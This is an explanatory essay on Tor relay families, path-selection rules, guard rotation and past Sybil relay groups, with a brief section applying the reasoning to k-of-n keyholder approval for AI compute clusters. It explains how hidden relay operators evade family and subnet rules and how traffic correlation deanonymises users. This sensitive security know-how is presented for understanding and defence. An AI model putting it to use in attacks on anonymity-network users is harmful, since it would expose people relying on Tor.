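# Tor relay families, path selection and what they teach about choosing independent keyholders for AI compute

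## What does Tor do, and why must its relays be independent?

Tor is a network of volunteer-run servers, called relays, that hides who is communicating with whom on the internet. Without Tor, someone who opens a website shows the site their IP address, the number that locates their device on the internet, and shows their internet provider which site they are visiting. Tor hides both by passing the traffic through a chain of three relays. The relay that deals with the user is then a different machine from the one that deals with the website, and ideally the two belong to unconnected people. Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson described the design in *Tor* (2004), when the network had 32 relays on two continents. By 16 November 2026 it had 9,414, according to *Consensus Health* (2026), a status page from the Tor Project, which develops the software.

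### A circuit, step by step

The chain of relays is called a circuit. The client, which is the Tor software on the user's machine, builds it one relay at a time. The client opens an encrypted connection to the first relay, the guard, and agrees on a secret key with it. It then connects through the guard to the middle relay, and through both to the exit, agreeing on a separate key with each. It cuts its traffic into cells of equal size (514 bytes in current versions, per the Tor Project's *Tor specifications*) and wraps each cell in three layers of encryption, one for each key. Each relay removes one layer. After removing the last one, the exit opens a normal connection to the website. Replies come back along the same path, with each relay adding a layer and the client removing all three.

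The guard has the user's IP address, because the user connects to it directly, and the address of the middle relay, but not those of the exit or the website. The middle relay has the addresses of the guard and the exit, but not those of the user or the website. The exit has the addresses of the middle relay and the website. An eavesdropper wants to link the user to the website, and no single relay has both addresses.

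Two relays would not be enough, because the exit would then connect directly to the guard. Clients keep the same guard for months, so knowing the guard would give the exit a partial fingerprint of the user. *One Fast Guard for Life (or 9 months)*, a 2014 paper by Dingledine, Hopper and colleagues, estimates that with one guard per client, the median user would share a guard with roughly 2,000 others, but one user in a hundred would share it with fewer than 100.

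### How the client picks its relays

Every hour a small group of trusted servers, the directory authorities, signs the consensus, a list of all running relays. Clients choose relays only from this list, at random but in proportion to each relay's consensus weight, a score based mainly on its measured bandwidth. The authorities also publish correction factors for each position in the circuit, because relays able to serve as guards or exits may be scarce or plentiful. An adversary's strength is best measured as a share of guard weight or exit weight rather than as a number of relays, since a few fast relays can outweigh hundreds of slow ones.

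The Tor Project's *Path selection and constraints* specifies that the client picks the exit first, then the guard, then the middle. The client never puts two relays in the same circuit if they declare a common operator or are in the same block of addresses. It picks a new exit and middle for each circuit but reuses a very small number of guards.

### Why two ends are enough

Encryption hides what the cells contain but does little to hide their timing. If a user's machine sends a burst of cells to the guard, a matching burst leaves the exit a moment later. In traffic correlation, an observer matches the timing and volume of traffic at two points to show that it is the same flow. An observer who can do this at both ends of a circuit can link the user to the website without breaking any encryption.

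Controlling the middle relay does not help with the attack. An adversary who controls the middle and the exit knows the website and the guard, but not the user. One who controls the guard and the exit doesn't need the middle, because the traffic's timing pattern is still recognizable after passing through it. Running or watching the website works as well as controlling the exit. The Tor Project concedes in *How Tor uses entry guards to protect users from correlation attacks* that researchers know of no practical low-latency design that reliably stops this attack. Older anonymous email systems resisted far stronger observers by delaying and reordering messages to blur the pattern, but this made them too slow for web browsing.

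How often does an adversary hold both ends? Let g be its share of guard weight and e its share of exit weight. If the client draws guard and exit independently, the probability that both are hostile is

g × e.

With 10% of each, that is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1% of circuits.

Independence matters because an operator's chance of seeing both ends of a circuit is its share of guard weight multiplied by its share of exit weight. If five operators each have 10% of guard weight and 10% of exit weight, and do not share what they see, each could observe both ends of 1% of circuits, so 5% of circuits are exposed to one of them. If all five secretly answer to one owner, that owner has half of the guard weight and half of the exit weight, and sees both ends of 25% of circuits, even though no relay has been added and the consensus looks the same.

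### What a fixed guard changes

One per cent per circuit sounds tolerable until one remembers how many circuits a person builds. The Tor Project's *Tor Guard Specification* gives the sum. If F is the chance that an adversary sees both ends of one circuit, and the client draws all its relays afresh every time, the chance that the adversary catches at least one of C circuits is

1 − (1 − F)^C.

If F is 1%, the probability is 39.5% after 50 circuits and 99.3% after 500, so the adversary eventually gets a sample of every user's traffic.

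Suppose instead that each client picks one guard and keeps it. About 90% of users get an honest guard, and as long as they keep it, the adversary cannot use its relays to observe both ends of any of their circuits. The other 10% get a hostile guard. They still pick a new exit for each circuit, so each has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of using at least one hostile exit within 50 circuits.

A fixed guard doesn't change the average exposure, since a tenth of users with a tenth of their circuits exposed is still 1% of all circuits. It concentrates the exposure on a few users and leaves the rest unexposed. This is better if being observed once causes most of the harm. The Tor Project assumes it does, because it considers an attacker who samples a user's activity to be as bad, for most users, as one who watches all the time.

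The number of guards therefore matters a lot. The table applies the same calculation to other arrangements. It assumes that draws are independent, that hostile relays hold 10% of guard weight and 10% of exit weight, and that guards don't change during the 50 circuits.

| Guards per client | Users who ever use a hostile guard | Users seen at both ends at least once | Share of all circuits seen at both ends |
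|---|---|---|---|
| New guard for every circuit | 99.5% | 39.5% | 1% |
| Three fixed guards | 27.1% | 22.6% | 1% |
| Two fixed guards | 19.0% | 17.6% | 1% |
| One fixed guard | 10.0% | 9.9% | 1% |

Tor originally had no guards and chose entry relays at random. It has since used each of the three fixed arrangements as its default. In 2014 it went from three guards to one, to reduce the number of points where someone could watch a client enter the network. It increased the number to two in 2022. In a notice to relay operators, *We're trying out guard-n-primary-guards-to-use=2*, Roger explained that some guards were badly overloaded while others had room, and acknowledged that the change altered the tradeoff between performance and safety. The setting was still two in November 2026, so the one-guard calculation above makes the present network look slightly safer than it is.

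Under the suggested values in the Tor Project's *Appendices* to the guard specification, a client drops a guard once 120 days have passed since it put the guard on its list and 60 days since it first used it. Each replacement is another random draw that could pick an adversary's relay. Perry (2018), in *The move to two guard nodes*, estimated that an adversary with a tenth of the network has an even chance of becoming a guard for a given two-guard client after four rotations, which take about 14 months. The risk was far higher when clients held three guards and replaced each after 30 to 60 days. The 2014 guard paper cites a simulation by Johnson and colleagues in which an adversary with 10% of guard capacity and one fast exit had an 80% chance of compromising at least one circuit of any given user within six months. The old schedule meant roughly 12 to 15 draws in that time. The chance that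 at least one draw picks the adversary's guard is 1 − 0.9^12 = 72% for 12 draws and 1 − 0.9^15 = 79% for 15, close to the simulation's 80%.

### Observers who run no relay

These calculations all assume an adversary who operates relays. But correlation only requires observing the traffic, which an adversary can also do at other points in the network.

The internet consists of many thousands of autonomous systems (ASes). An AS is a network under one administration, such as an internet provider's, that exchanges routes with others. Neighbouring ASes use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach, and a packet's path follows from those announcements. Many ASes exchange traffic at internet exchange points (IXPs), shared sites where their equipment connects. The Tor client chooses the guard, but a packet travelling from the user to that guard may cross several ASes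 and one or two IXPs that the client cannot choose.

An AS that carries traffic both between the user and the guard and between the exit and the website can link the user to the website by correlating the two flows. On the first stretch it sees the user's IP address and an encrypted flow, and on the second it sees the website's address and a flow with the same timing pattern. The AS can do this without running a relay, appearing in the consensus, or having any dealings with the operators of the guard and the exit, who may be strangers to each other. *Sociotechnical Aspects of Tor Relay Rejection* (Dejaeghere, Goffaux and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats relay adversaries and network-level adversaries as separate classes in its simulations of attacks on Tor.

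The formula g × e does not apply neatly to the second class. A client picks relays at random, with published probabilities, but whether a given network lies on both stretches depends on where the user, the relays and the website are, and on which networks connect to which. Outsiders can only partly reconstruct this. Dejaeghere and colleagues point out that two ASes may connect directly or at several exchange points, and that there is no simple way to tell which route the traffic takes.

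### What Tor sets out to resist

Dingledine and colleagues stated in 2004 that Tor, like all practical low-latency systems, does not protect against a "global passive adversary", meaning one who can watch every link at once. They assumed an opponent who observes some fraction of the traffic, can alter or delay traffic, runs some relays and compromises some fraction of the others. They designed Tor to keep such an opponent from working out where to look. They did not promise to stop an opponent who already suspects that two parties are communicating from confirming it by watching both ends.

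Perry's *A New Threat Model for the Tor Protocol* (2023), a proposal still open for discussion, keeps this picture as a baseline but notes that the product of two shares holds only while relay selection stays independent, and an active attacker can interfere with the selection. In the worst case he describes, a hostile guard alters a cell in a way that only a partner exit can recognise and undo. If the circuit ends at any other exit, the altered cell fails its check and the circuit collapses. The client takes this for an ordinary fault and keeps building circuits through the same guard until one ends at the partner exit. Controlling the guard is then enough to capture the user's traffic, so in the running example the adversary's share of circuits rises from 1% to 10%. If the attacker also controls the user's internet connection and blocks every guard but its own, it captures every circuit,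 and Perry judges Tor in that situation less secure than a VPN with a single server. The Tor Project has developed a new encryption scheme, Counter Galois Onion, to prevent this cell-altering attack.

### From relays to keyholders

A Tor circuit protects its user as long as two particular relays do not pool what they know. Other systems spread trust over several parties to control an action, usually with a k-of-n threshold, which requires at least k of n keyholders to agree before the action goes ahead. Such a rule could govern AI compute, the chips that train and run AI models. For example, a large cluster might start only after three of five keyholders, in different countries, approve.

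Suppose an attacker needs three of five keyholders and has an independent one in ten chance of winning over each. The attacker then has about a 0.9% chance of success. If one government, company or supplier can compel all five, the attacker needs to win over only that party. At the same odds, the chance of success is 10%, even though the scheme still formally requires three keyholders.

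## How does Tor decide that two relays belong together?

A Tor client cannot find out who runs a relay, so it checks whether the operators have publicly declared two relays members of one family, meaning that the same person or organisation runs them, and it compares the relays' addresses. Under the subnet rule, two relays cannot be in the same circuit if their IPv4 addresses share the first 16 bits (a /16 range) or their IPv6 addresses share the first 32. The family rule works only if operators tell the truth, but the subnet rule works without their help and catches, for instance, several machines rented in one data centre.

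### Drawing a circuit from seven relays

The client chooses the exit before the guard and the middle. According to the Tor Project's path specification, it considers only relays whose published policy might allow the connection it needs to make, and it excludes any that most of the responsible directory authorities have flagged as bad. It picks the exit by weighted random choice, and each relay it adds after that must be compatible with those already in the circuit.

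The table shows an invented network of seven relays, with weights already corrected for each position. The client has two guards, Alder and Birch, and has just drawn Cedar as its exit. Cedar had a 50 in 80 chance of being drawn, and Elm had a 30 in 80 chance.

| Relay | Serves as | Weight | Declared family | IPv4 address | Once Cedar is the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | guard or middle | 30 | Red | 10.1.5.9 | Out: same family as Cedar |
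| Birch | guard or middle | 20 | none | 10.2.8.4 | Becomes the guard |
| Cedar | exit | 50 | Red | 10.3.1.1 | Exit |
| Elm | exit | 30 | none | 10.4.7.7 | Not needed |
| Fir | middle | 40 | none | 10.3.200.6 | Out: same /16 as Cedar |
| Hazel | middle | 30 | none | 10.5.2.2 | Middle, with 75% probability |
| Larch | middle | 10 | none | 10.6.9.1 | Middle, with 25% probability |

The family rule excludes Alder as both a guard and a middle relay. The subnet rule excludes Fir because its address and Cedar's both begin with 10.3, although the two relays' operators may not know each other. Birch is already in the circuit, so Tor chooses the middle relay from Hazel and Larch, weighted 30 to 10.

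If the client had drawn Elm, neither rule would have excluded any relays. The client could have used either guard, and Fir could have been the middle relay.

### Why each relay must name the other

Tor introduced relay families in 2004. Operators listed their other relays in each relay's configuration, under an option called MyFamily, and the relay published the list in its descriptor, a public description of the relay. Two relays counted as family only if each listed the other. *Happy Families* (nickm, 2025) explains that without this rule, an attacker could claim all the relays it doesn't run as its family.

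If a one-sided claim were enough, a hostile operator of Elm in the invented network could list Alder, Birch, Fir, Hazel and Larch as family. A client that drew Elm as its exit would then have to discard both of its guards and every middle relay, and could combine Elm only with other relays that the operator had set up and left off the list. For the adversary with 10% of guard weight and 10% of exit weight, this rule would raise the share of circuits it controls at both ends from 1% to 10%, because every circuit that ended at one of its exits would have to begin at one of its guards.

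Mutual naming closes this hole at a price. In a family of N relays, each must list the other N − 1, so the family as a whole publishes

N × (N − 1)

entries. Ten relays need 90 entries, and 270 relays need 72,630. Mathewson (2020), in *Better performance and usability for the MyFamily option (v2)*, gave 270 as the approximate size of the largest family at the time. Family lists then took up a little over 55% of the microdescriptors, the condensed relay descriptions that clients download. By May 2025, according to nickm, they took up about 85%, or 32% after compression.

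The lists were also a nuisance to maintain, because adding one relay meant changing the configuration of every other relay in the family. Clients test relays in pairs, so if an entry is missing, they treat those two relays as unrelated even if both are correctly linked to all the rest. Mathewson considered having the authorities work out complete families from the published lists. He advised against it, partly because finding every group whose members all name one another is computationally hard in general, and hostile relays could publish lists designed to slow it down.

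### One certificate instead of a list

Mathewson's Tor proposal 321 replaces the list with a signature. The operator generates one secret key for the whole family and uses it to sign a certificate for each relay's identity key. Each relay includes its certificate in its descriptor, and the authorities copy the family key's identifier into the relay's microdescriptor. A client treats two relays as family if they have the same family identifier.

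A relay still joins a family only if both the relay's operator and the holder of the family key agree. The relay needs a certificate signed by the family key, and that certificate counts only if it appears in a descriptor that the relay itself has signed. Each relay now publishes one certificate however large the family grows, and operators can add a relay without changing the others' configuration.

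The key is the new weak point. The Tor Project's guide for operators recommends copying it to every relay, so someone who breaks into one relay can sign other relays into the family. Mathewson thought this risk was tolerable. A thief who used the key would only bar their own relays from sharing circuits with the family's, and the operator can switch to a new key. According to the guide, the operator can avoid a gap by keeping both keys on the relays for a few days, so that they belong to two families at once, and then withdrawing the old key. For more safety, operators can keep the key offline and sign each certificate by hand.

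The main gain is lower bandwidth use. Tor planned to remove the family lists together with an obsolete type of encryption key, and nickm estimated that this would shrink compressed microdescriptors to about a quarter of their size. Microdescriptors make up around 70% of what a new client must download before it can connect, so the whole download would shrink by roughly half.

Certificates do nothing about an operator who declares no family at all. Joining one remains as voluntary as it was in 2004.

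### The changeover in 2026

The first stable version of Tor that supports certificates, in the 0.4.9 series, came out on 12 February 2026. Older clients use only lists, so operators had to keep both lists and certificates up to date.

The lists stopped working properly for the largest operators, because Tor limits the size of a descriptor to prevent denial-of-service attacks and a list of many hundreds of relays does not fit. Alex acknowledged in *Upcoming Stabilization of Tor 0.4.9.x* that these operators had to divide their relays into several smaller families. Relays in different families do not name each other, so an older client treats them as if unconnected people ran them and may put two of them in one circuit. In April 2026, nusenu, who maintains a tool that many operators use to configure their relays, warned of this and urged users of older clients to upgrade at once.

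How much protection is lost depends on how the operator divides its relays. If it spreads its guards and exits evenly over three subsets, an older client can choose two thirds of the guard and exit pairs that the family rule should forbid, except any that the subnet rule blocks.

Support for the older Tor 0.4.8 series ended on 1 June 2026, and the same day nusenu announced a version of relayor that no longer wrote family lists. The thread *relayor v26.2.0 is released* (nusenu, 2026) records the dispute. Sebastian Hahn objected that old clients still worked on the network and would lose protection without warning. He preferred an update that made them stop working. Alex and Georg Koppen also thought the change was premature. nusenu replied that the directory authorities had never acted against relays with incomplete family declarations, and asked them to start with the relays that also endangered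 users of current versions. nusenu also advised operators with relays in more than one /16 or IPv6 /32 range to delay the upgrade.

That advice reflects the overlap between the two rules. If all of an operator's relays share an address block, the subnet rule already stops Tor from using two of them in the same circuit. In February, tor_appliedprivacy.net (2026) had announced in *appliedprivacy.net relays moved to the happy family setup* that it was dropping the lists because all its relays were in one small address range. Alex replied that the Tor developers did not recommend this, and that anyone who did it should make sure the IPv6 addresses matched too.

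The developers had their own reason to end support for old clients. They could not remove the lists and the obsolete keys without breaking every version before 0.4.9 (ahf, 2026, *Sunsetting Tor 0.4.8*). In early June, 1,598 relays with about 19% of the network's advertised bandwidth were still running the older series (Koppen, *PSA*).

The *tor daemon Changelog*, a third-party summary of the official release notes, describes three later releases. The first, on 8 September, made the authorities reject relays on 0.4.8. The second, on 28 October, introduced microdescriptors without family lists. It also declared new features compulsory, which made older clients shut down, and had other side effects that sent large numbers of clients to the same servers at once. An emergency release on 4 November withdrew part of the requirement and put a dummy value where the obsolete key had been.

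It is unclear from the notes whether 0.4.8 clients can connect again, and there is no record in them of the family lists being restored. An old client that does connect may therefore have only the subnet rule to stop it from putting two of one operator's relays in the same circuit. Before the change, this was a problem with the few operators too large for one list, but without the lists it extends to every family with relays in more than one address block.

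Until a release on 7 October, current clients had the smaller fault of ignoring the expiry dates of family certificates. Tor now treats a relay's whole descriptor as expired when any of its family certificates expires, which takes the relay out of use.

### What the rule is worth for an honest operator

An operator that properly declares its relays gives up the chance to see both ends of a circuit. The table uses figures for 6 August 2026 from a dashboard published by 1AEO, one of the largest relay operators. The last column multiplies the two shares to give the proportion of circuits in which that operator would run both ends if Tor had no family or subnet rule.

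| Operator | Relays | Guard weight | Exit weight | Circuits with both ends there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothingtohide.nl | 634 | 7.95% | 24.43% | 1.94% |
| prsv.ch | 316 | 8.41% | 1.17% | 0.10% |
| 1aeo.com | 1,065 | 9.06% | 0% | 0% |
| artikel10.org | 152 | 0% | 9.25% | 0% |
| for-privacy.net | 84 | 0.89% | 1.17% | 0.01% |

Without the rules, nothingtohide.nl would be at both ends of about one circuit in fifty. With two guards per client, this exposure would fall on the roughly 15% of users who had at least one of the operator's guards (1 − 0.9205²). A user with one of these guards would send about half of their circuits through it, and 24% of those would leave through one of the operator's exits, or 12% of the user's circuits. Over 50 circuits, nearly all such users would be exposed at least once.

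The 1.94% is an upper limit on what the family rule alone prevents, because the subnet rule would separate some of these relays anyway. For most of the other large operators, the family rule prevents almost nothing, since they run either guards or exits and cannot appear at both ends of a circuit. Specialising in one position protects users even if their client is too old to recognise the family.

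The figures are less exact than their decimals suggest, for two reasons. First, the dashboard groups relays by the contact details that operators publish, which may not match the families they declare. Relays without contact details appear as one entry with 16.51% of guard weight, although nobody has shown that they have a single owner. Second, the dashboard takes its data from the Tor Project's Onionoo service. In June, nusenu, who had stopped updating similar statistics because of problems with this data, said that its quality had not recovered from a change to the collection software on 2 April.

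### How a forbidden pair gives a guard away

A client that follows these rules behaves differently depending on its guard, and others can observe the difference. In the invented network, an internet provider that sees the client send a circuit's traffic to Alder knows that the exit cannot be Cedar, so it must be Elm.

Perry (2025) lists six leaks of this type in *Relaxing Path Restrictions in Arti*. This proposal, number 354, would drop most of the restrictions from Arti, the Tor Project's new version of Tor, written in the programming language Rust. In one of the leaks, the rules keep a client from ever using certain exits, so a website that recognises the user, for example by a login, can notice which exits never appear and draw conclusions about the guard.

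The August figures show how quickly this could work. Take a user who has set Tor to use a single fixed guard, and suppose that nothingtohide.nl runs it. The client can never use that operator's exits, because it has no other guard to combine with them. Other users come through those exits 24.43% of the time. Suppose the user logs in to a website 20 times, each time over a new circuit. A user without the restriction would miss all of that operator's exits with a probability of

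0.7557^20 ≈ 0.4%.

Before the first visit, the website could put the chance that the user's guard belonged to nothingtohide.nl at only 7.95%. If the website knows that the user keeps a single guard, then after 20 visits without an exit from nothingtohide.nl, there is about a 96% chance that the guard is one of that operator's 150 machines (0.0795 ÷ (0.0795 + 0.9205 × 0.0037)).

Most users are better protected because their clients have two guards. When the exit belongs to the same family as one guard, the client uses the other, and the website sees nothing unusual. But at these shares, about 0.6% of users (0.0795²) would get both guards from nothingtohide.nl. To use that operator's exits, their clients have to connect to a third guard, and the user's internet provider can see the new connection and then knows whose exit the user is going through. Perry considers the leaks worst for users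 with one fixed guard or one bridge (an unlisted entry relay for people whose network blocks Tor).

Learning the guard tells an adversary which machine to watch, hack or serve with a court order, though it does not identify the user. Perry argues that this makes the rest of the attack much easier. The adversary can compare a website's traffic with that of a single guard instead of searching the traffic of the whole network.

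### Onion services already have exceptions

The problem is worse for onion services, which are sites that people can reach only through Tor and that hide their own location. The visitor chooses a relay where the two will meet, called the rendezvous point, and the service has to build a circuit to it. An attacker can pose as a visitor and request one relay after another. If the service refused relays from its guard's family, the attacker could identify that family from the requests that failed.

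Attackers can also find the guard without using the family rule. The Tor Project's *Tor Vanguards Specification* describes how they make a service build circuits repeatedly until it picks one of their relays as the middle relay, which has the guard's address. Services can defend against this with vanguards, small fixed sets of relays for the second and third positions. But these sets are so small that strict rules could leave a service with no permitted path.

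*Proposal 292* (Perry, 2018) therefore relaxed the rules for paths with vanguards. Relays from the same family or the same /16 range may appear anywhere in such a path, and the guard may also serve as the rendezvous point or as the relay just before it. The current path specification includes these exceptions and applies its constraints to "most" paths.

### The case for dropping most of the restrictions

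Proposal 354 would extend much of this freedom to ordinary circuits. Perry thinks the restrictions reduce the risk of correlation at both ends of a circuit but make a user's guard easier to discover, and that this trade is not worth it for Tor. The restrictions prevent correlation only by honest relays, because a malicious operator can evade them by leaving its family undeclared and renting addresses in different ranges. The information they leak about the guard, however, helps malicious observers as much as anyone.

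Perry makes a similar argument about the subnet rule. Someone watching a network from outside sees many circuits mixed together in one connection, which he says makes correlation less accurate than it is for someone running relays. An adversary would therefore rather run relays than monitor a particular /16 range.

Under the proposed rules, Arti would choose the exit and the guard without regard to family or subnet, and would apply both tests only between the middle and the exit. In the earlier example, with Cedar as the exit, the client could keep using Alder as its guard even though Red runs both. It still could not use Fir as the middle, because Fir shares an address range with Cedar. The client would also reject any path that used the same relay twice in a row or returned to a relay after a single hop, since relays refuse to build such circuits. The Tor Project's *Circuit Path Restriction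 Application Revamp* attributes the idea of restricting only middles to nickm.

The remaining rule is meant for operators who are honest but careless. Suppose Red logs more than it should and the logs leak. If Red ran all three relays, anyone could use the logs to trace a circuit from the user to the website. Someone else's relay in the middle leaves a gap in the logs. But Alder's log would still show the user connecting to the middle relay, and Cedar's would show the same middle relay connecting to the exit at about the same time. On a quiet relay, that could be enough to match the two. Today's rules leave a wider gap, because one declared operator's logs never cover both ends of an ordinary circuit.

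The proposal would let nothingtohide.nl hold both ends of the 1.94% of circuits that the rules now keep from it. Whether that matters depends on how safe an honest operator's machines are. Perry divides operators into malicious ones, who can ignore the rules, and honest ones, who do no harm unless their logs leak. But an intruder could take over an honest operator's relays, or a court could order the operator to record traffic. Either the intruder or the court could then observe both ends of all those circuits without setting up any relays.

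Perry's strongest evidence is his claim that every successful real-world traffic analysis attack on Tor relied on discovering the guard or on other extra information about the user's local network. He adds that he knows of no case in which relays correlated both ends without such help. The first claim is good evidence that leaks about guards are dangerous. The second is weaker, because a relay that only records timing leaves no trace. *Happy Families*, the Tor Project's post announcing family certificates, shows some of the same doubt about the rule. A footnote mentions research suggesting that the family requirement may be bad for security if applied rigidly.

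Tor has not settled the question. In April 2025, Mathewson wrote in *Call for comments on proposals 346, 354, and 358* that the developers hoped to implement the proposal soon and would change its status from "Open" to "Accepted" in about a week unless someone raised major objections. The published text was still marked "Open" in June 2026. The Tor Project's *Sketch implementation for proposal 354 (relaxed restrictions) in arti*, a task in Arti's development tracker, describes a first draft that might not be ready to merge. Perry does not plan to change the older C version, which Tor Browser still uses, so for most users the family and subnet rules still apply to the guard and the exit.

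## What happens when an operator hides that its relays belong together?

Joining a relay family is voluntary, so an outsider who suspects that two relays have the same owner cannot enrol them in one. Mathewson accepted this when he designed family certificates. He wrote that a hostile operator could publish false family lists, but would probably gain more by not listing a family at all. When one party poses as many independent ones like this, researchers call it a Sybil attack.

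The subnet rule tests only where a machine is, not who pays for it. Hosting companies rent out addresses in many ranges, and a customer can use several companies. If an operator spreads equally fast relays evenly over n ranges, the rule forbids only

1/n

of the pairs that could sit at the two ends of a circuit. That is half of them with two ranges, a tenth with ten and 2% with fifty.

### The relays of 2014

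On 4 July 2014, Tor staff found a group of about 115 relays that were exposing people who used onion services. arma (2014), in *Tor security advisory*, described the attack. (arma is the handle of Roger Dingledine.)

To reach an onion service, a client must first fetch the service's descriptor, a short record of how to contact it, from a relay acting as an onion-service directory. The lookup reveals the service's name to the directory relay and the user's IP address to the guard. The group had relays in both positions. Its directory relays sent the service's name back down the circuit, encoded as a pattern of two types of cell, and its guards watched for that pattern, which no honest relay produced. Each match linked a user's IP address to the service they had looked up. Services publish their descriptors through the same directories, so the attack could also reveal where a service was.

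The group held about 6.4% of guard capacity and ran for 155 days, from 30 January to 4 July. Each client used three guards at that time, so about 18% of clients would have had at least one of the group's relays as a guard at any one moment (1 − 0.936³). Under the old replacement schedule, a client would have picked a guard roughly 10 to 13 times over those five months, which gives a 48% to 58% chance of using one of the group's guards at some point. The true figure was probably lower, because new relays must run for a while before they can serve as guards.

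The subnet rule would not have stopped this attack, because the group's relays occupied two /16 ranges, with addresses beginning with either 50.7 or 204.45. Assuming clients applied the rule to directory lookups as they did to ordinary circuits, it would have blocked pairs of relays from the same range but allowed pairs with one relay from each. arma did not say how the relays were split between the ranges. If the relays were equally fast, the rule allowed about half of the possible pairs under an even split, and 23% if 100 relays were in one range and 15 in the other.

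The group was not well hidden. An automated scanner reported the relays when they joined, but Tor staff decided that they made up too small a share of the network to matter. Staff discovered the attack only after researchers who had been due to speak at the Black Hat security conference hinted at how such a signal could work. Tor then removed the relays, changed the relay software to block the signal and formed a group to watch for suspicious relays.

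The signal is the strongest evidence of the group's aim. When arma wrote, he could only guess who owned the relays. He thought they probably belonged to the same researchers, whose talk was no longer on the programme and who had stopped answering his emails. He did not know what data they had kept. If it was a research project, he considered it irresponsible, because the signal contained the service's actual name. Anyone else running a guard could have read it, and so could an agency that recorded the traffic and later broke the encryption between relays.

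### The exit relays of 2020

An attacker who only wants to tamper with traffic needs just one relay in a circuit. The Tor Project's 2020 *Tor security advisory* reports that in May staff found a group of exits that left almost all traffic alone but interfered with connections to a few cryptocurrency exchanges. If a user opened the unencrypted version of one of these exchanges' sites, the exit blocked the usual redirect to the encrypted version and could then read whatever the user sent.

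The group had about 23% of exit capacity. TechRadar's *Hackers have infiltrated Tor Browser and it can't get rid of them* (2020), which draws on nusenu's research, reports that the group peaked at 380 exit relays and that the activity dated back to January. The directory authorities removed the relays in May. In June, staff found a second group with about 19% of exit capacity carrying out a similar attack, and the authorities removed that too. nusenu's July message, *>23% Tor exit relay capacity found to be malicious*, put the June share at more than 20%. The Record's *Thousands of Tor exit nodes attacked cryptocurrency users over the past year* later reported that, despite these removals, the attack went on for over a year and involved thousands of relays.

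Neither the family rule nor fixed guards help here, because the attack needs only one relay, the exit. At a 23% share, 93% of users would go through at least one of the hostile exits within ten circuits (1 − 0.77^10), although only those who opened an unencrypted page on one of the chosen sites were at risk. Concealment did make the operator's relays harder to remove. The authorities can remove a declared family all at once, but they have to find the members of an undeclared one, and the operator can replace them in the meantime.

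Tor was short of people to do this work. In April 2020 it laid off a third of its staff because the pandemic had cut its income, and it moved the team that monitored relays to other tasks. In comments under the advisory, readers complained that volunteers had reported the relays weeks before the authorities removed them.

Tor staff saw the tampering directly. They inferred that one attacker was behind both groups because the attacks were similar and resumed quickly. The motive is also an inference, but the choice of sites strongly supports it. The Record reported that the attacker was believed to be swapping cryptocurrency addresses to steal payments. The Tor Project did not know whether any attacks on users had succeeded, and its advisory did not name an operator.

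### KAX17

Sending test traffic through an exit and checking what comes back can reveal tampering. The relays that nusenu named KAX17 showed no tampering. According to The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays* (2021), nusenu first noticed in 2019 a pattern among relays without contact details and traced it back to 2017. At its peak the group had more than 900 relays in over 50 autonomous systems. If each of those networks had supplied a separate address range and an equal share of the relays, the subnet rule would have forbidden less than 2% of the possible pairs of KAX17 relays.

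nusenu estimated that at one point a user had a 16% chance of entering Tor through the group, a 35% chance of using one of its middle relays and up to a 5% chance of leaving through it. If these peaks coincided, the group could see both ends of 0.8% of circuits (0.16 × 0.05). The middle relays may have mattered more, because they could expose the guards of onion services. A service without vanguards that built ten circuits would have used at least one of the group's middle relays with a probability of 98.7% (1 − 0.65^10).

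Tor staff were slow to identify the group. In *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network*, Koppen (writing as gk, 2022) recounted that in December 2020 staff noticed dozens of relays joining at exactly midnight on the first of each month and then gradually disappearing, and suspected a bug in Tor. In September 2021 they found relays that seemed to have one operator but had no family declaration or contact details. The authorities removed these relays, but similar ones kept appearing. In late October, a tip from an anonymous user led staff to the larger group.

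The authorities then removed roughly 600 relays in November (Koppen, 2021, *Recent rejection of relays*). None was an exit, and only a small fraction were guards. This is consistent with nusenu's figures, which are peaks over several years, but Koppen wrote on 1 December that staff had not finished checking those figures. Press accounts differ on when the authorities first acted. Gizmodo reported that they removed many of the relays in October 2019, whereas The Record reported that they removed the group's exits in October 2020.

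The group's aim is unknown. Koppen had no evidence that the relays had attacked anyone, and said the authorities had removed them as a precaution. nusenu also found no evidence of de-anonymisation, only that the group could have attempted it. Which relays belonged to the group is also partly inferred. gk attributed the monthly arrivals and the replacement relays to KAX17 because both stopped once staff were watching the group closely.

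nusenu argued that it was not a research project. Academic studies usually last a limited time and use fewer than 100 relays in one or two networks, and researchers do not replace relays after their removal. The operator had also once used an email address on some of the relays that later turned up on a Tor mailing list, arguing against the removal of relays like its own. These points make a research project unlikely, but they describe how researchers normally behave, and the 2014 group, which arma believed was run by researchers, had about 115 relays. The Record concluded that the signs pointed to a state, mainly because someone had paid for hundreds of fast servers without any financial return. Neither nusenu nor the Tor Project would say who was responsible. In 2024, nusenu (2024) noted that the group's activity might fit the period in which German police reportedly traced onion services,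 but added "maybe, maybe not".

### Looking for hidden families

Relays in an undeclared family often resemble each other in ways their operator has not thought to disguise. *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* (Winter, Ensafi and colleagues, 2016) presents sybilhunter, a tool that compares relays by appearance, such as their configuration, and by behaviour, such as when they are online. In nine years of archived network data, the researchers found botnets, academic experiments and relays that hijacked Bitcoin transactions.

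Relays that start, change and stop together may well have the same operator. But a power failure in a data centre also takes down unrelated relays together, and many operators restart their relays soon after a new Tor release. People can also notice a real pattern and explain it away, as they did with the monthly arrivals of KAX17's relays. An operator who knows the method can evade it by starting relays at different times.

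Configuration has similar limits. Most of the 2014 relays were easy to pick out afterwards because they shared the name "Unnamed", a version of Tor and two address ranges. But relays run by unrelated, honest operators can also look alike if the operators keep the default settings or use the same setup tool. The Tor Project noted in 2020 that many volunteers rent from the same few cheap hosting companies, so ten new relays could belong to ten new volunteers or one large operator.

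Even a small error rate is a problem because Tor's 9,414 relays form about 44 million pairs. A test that wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 10,000 would produce about 4,400 false matches. Each mistaken removal reduces the network's bandwidth. The Register's report on the study, *Tor takes aim against malicious nodes on the network* (2016), pointed out that not every operator of undeclared relays is an attacker. gk gives the example of an operator who has forgotten to set the family option. Staff therefore try to fix the problem with the operator before they recommend removal, which needs the agreement of a majority of the directory authorities.

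Exits can be tested more directly with exitmap, a scanner that sends traffic from a single client through every exit and checks for interference. Tor staff keep some of its tests secret so that attackers cannot recognise them. Exitmap cannot detect a relay that only records traffic, and it can easily miss an attack on a few sites that nobody thought to test.

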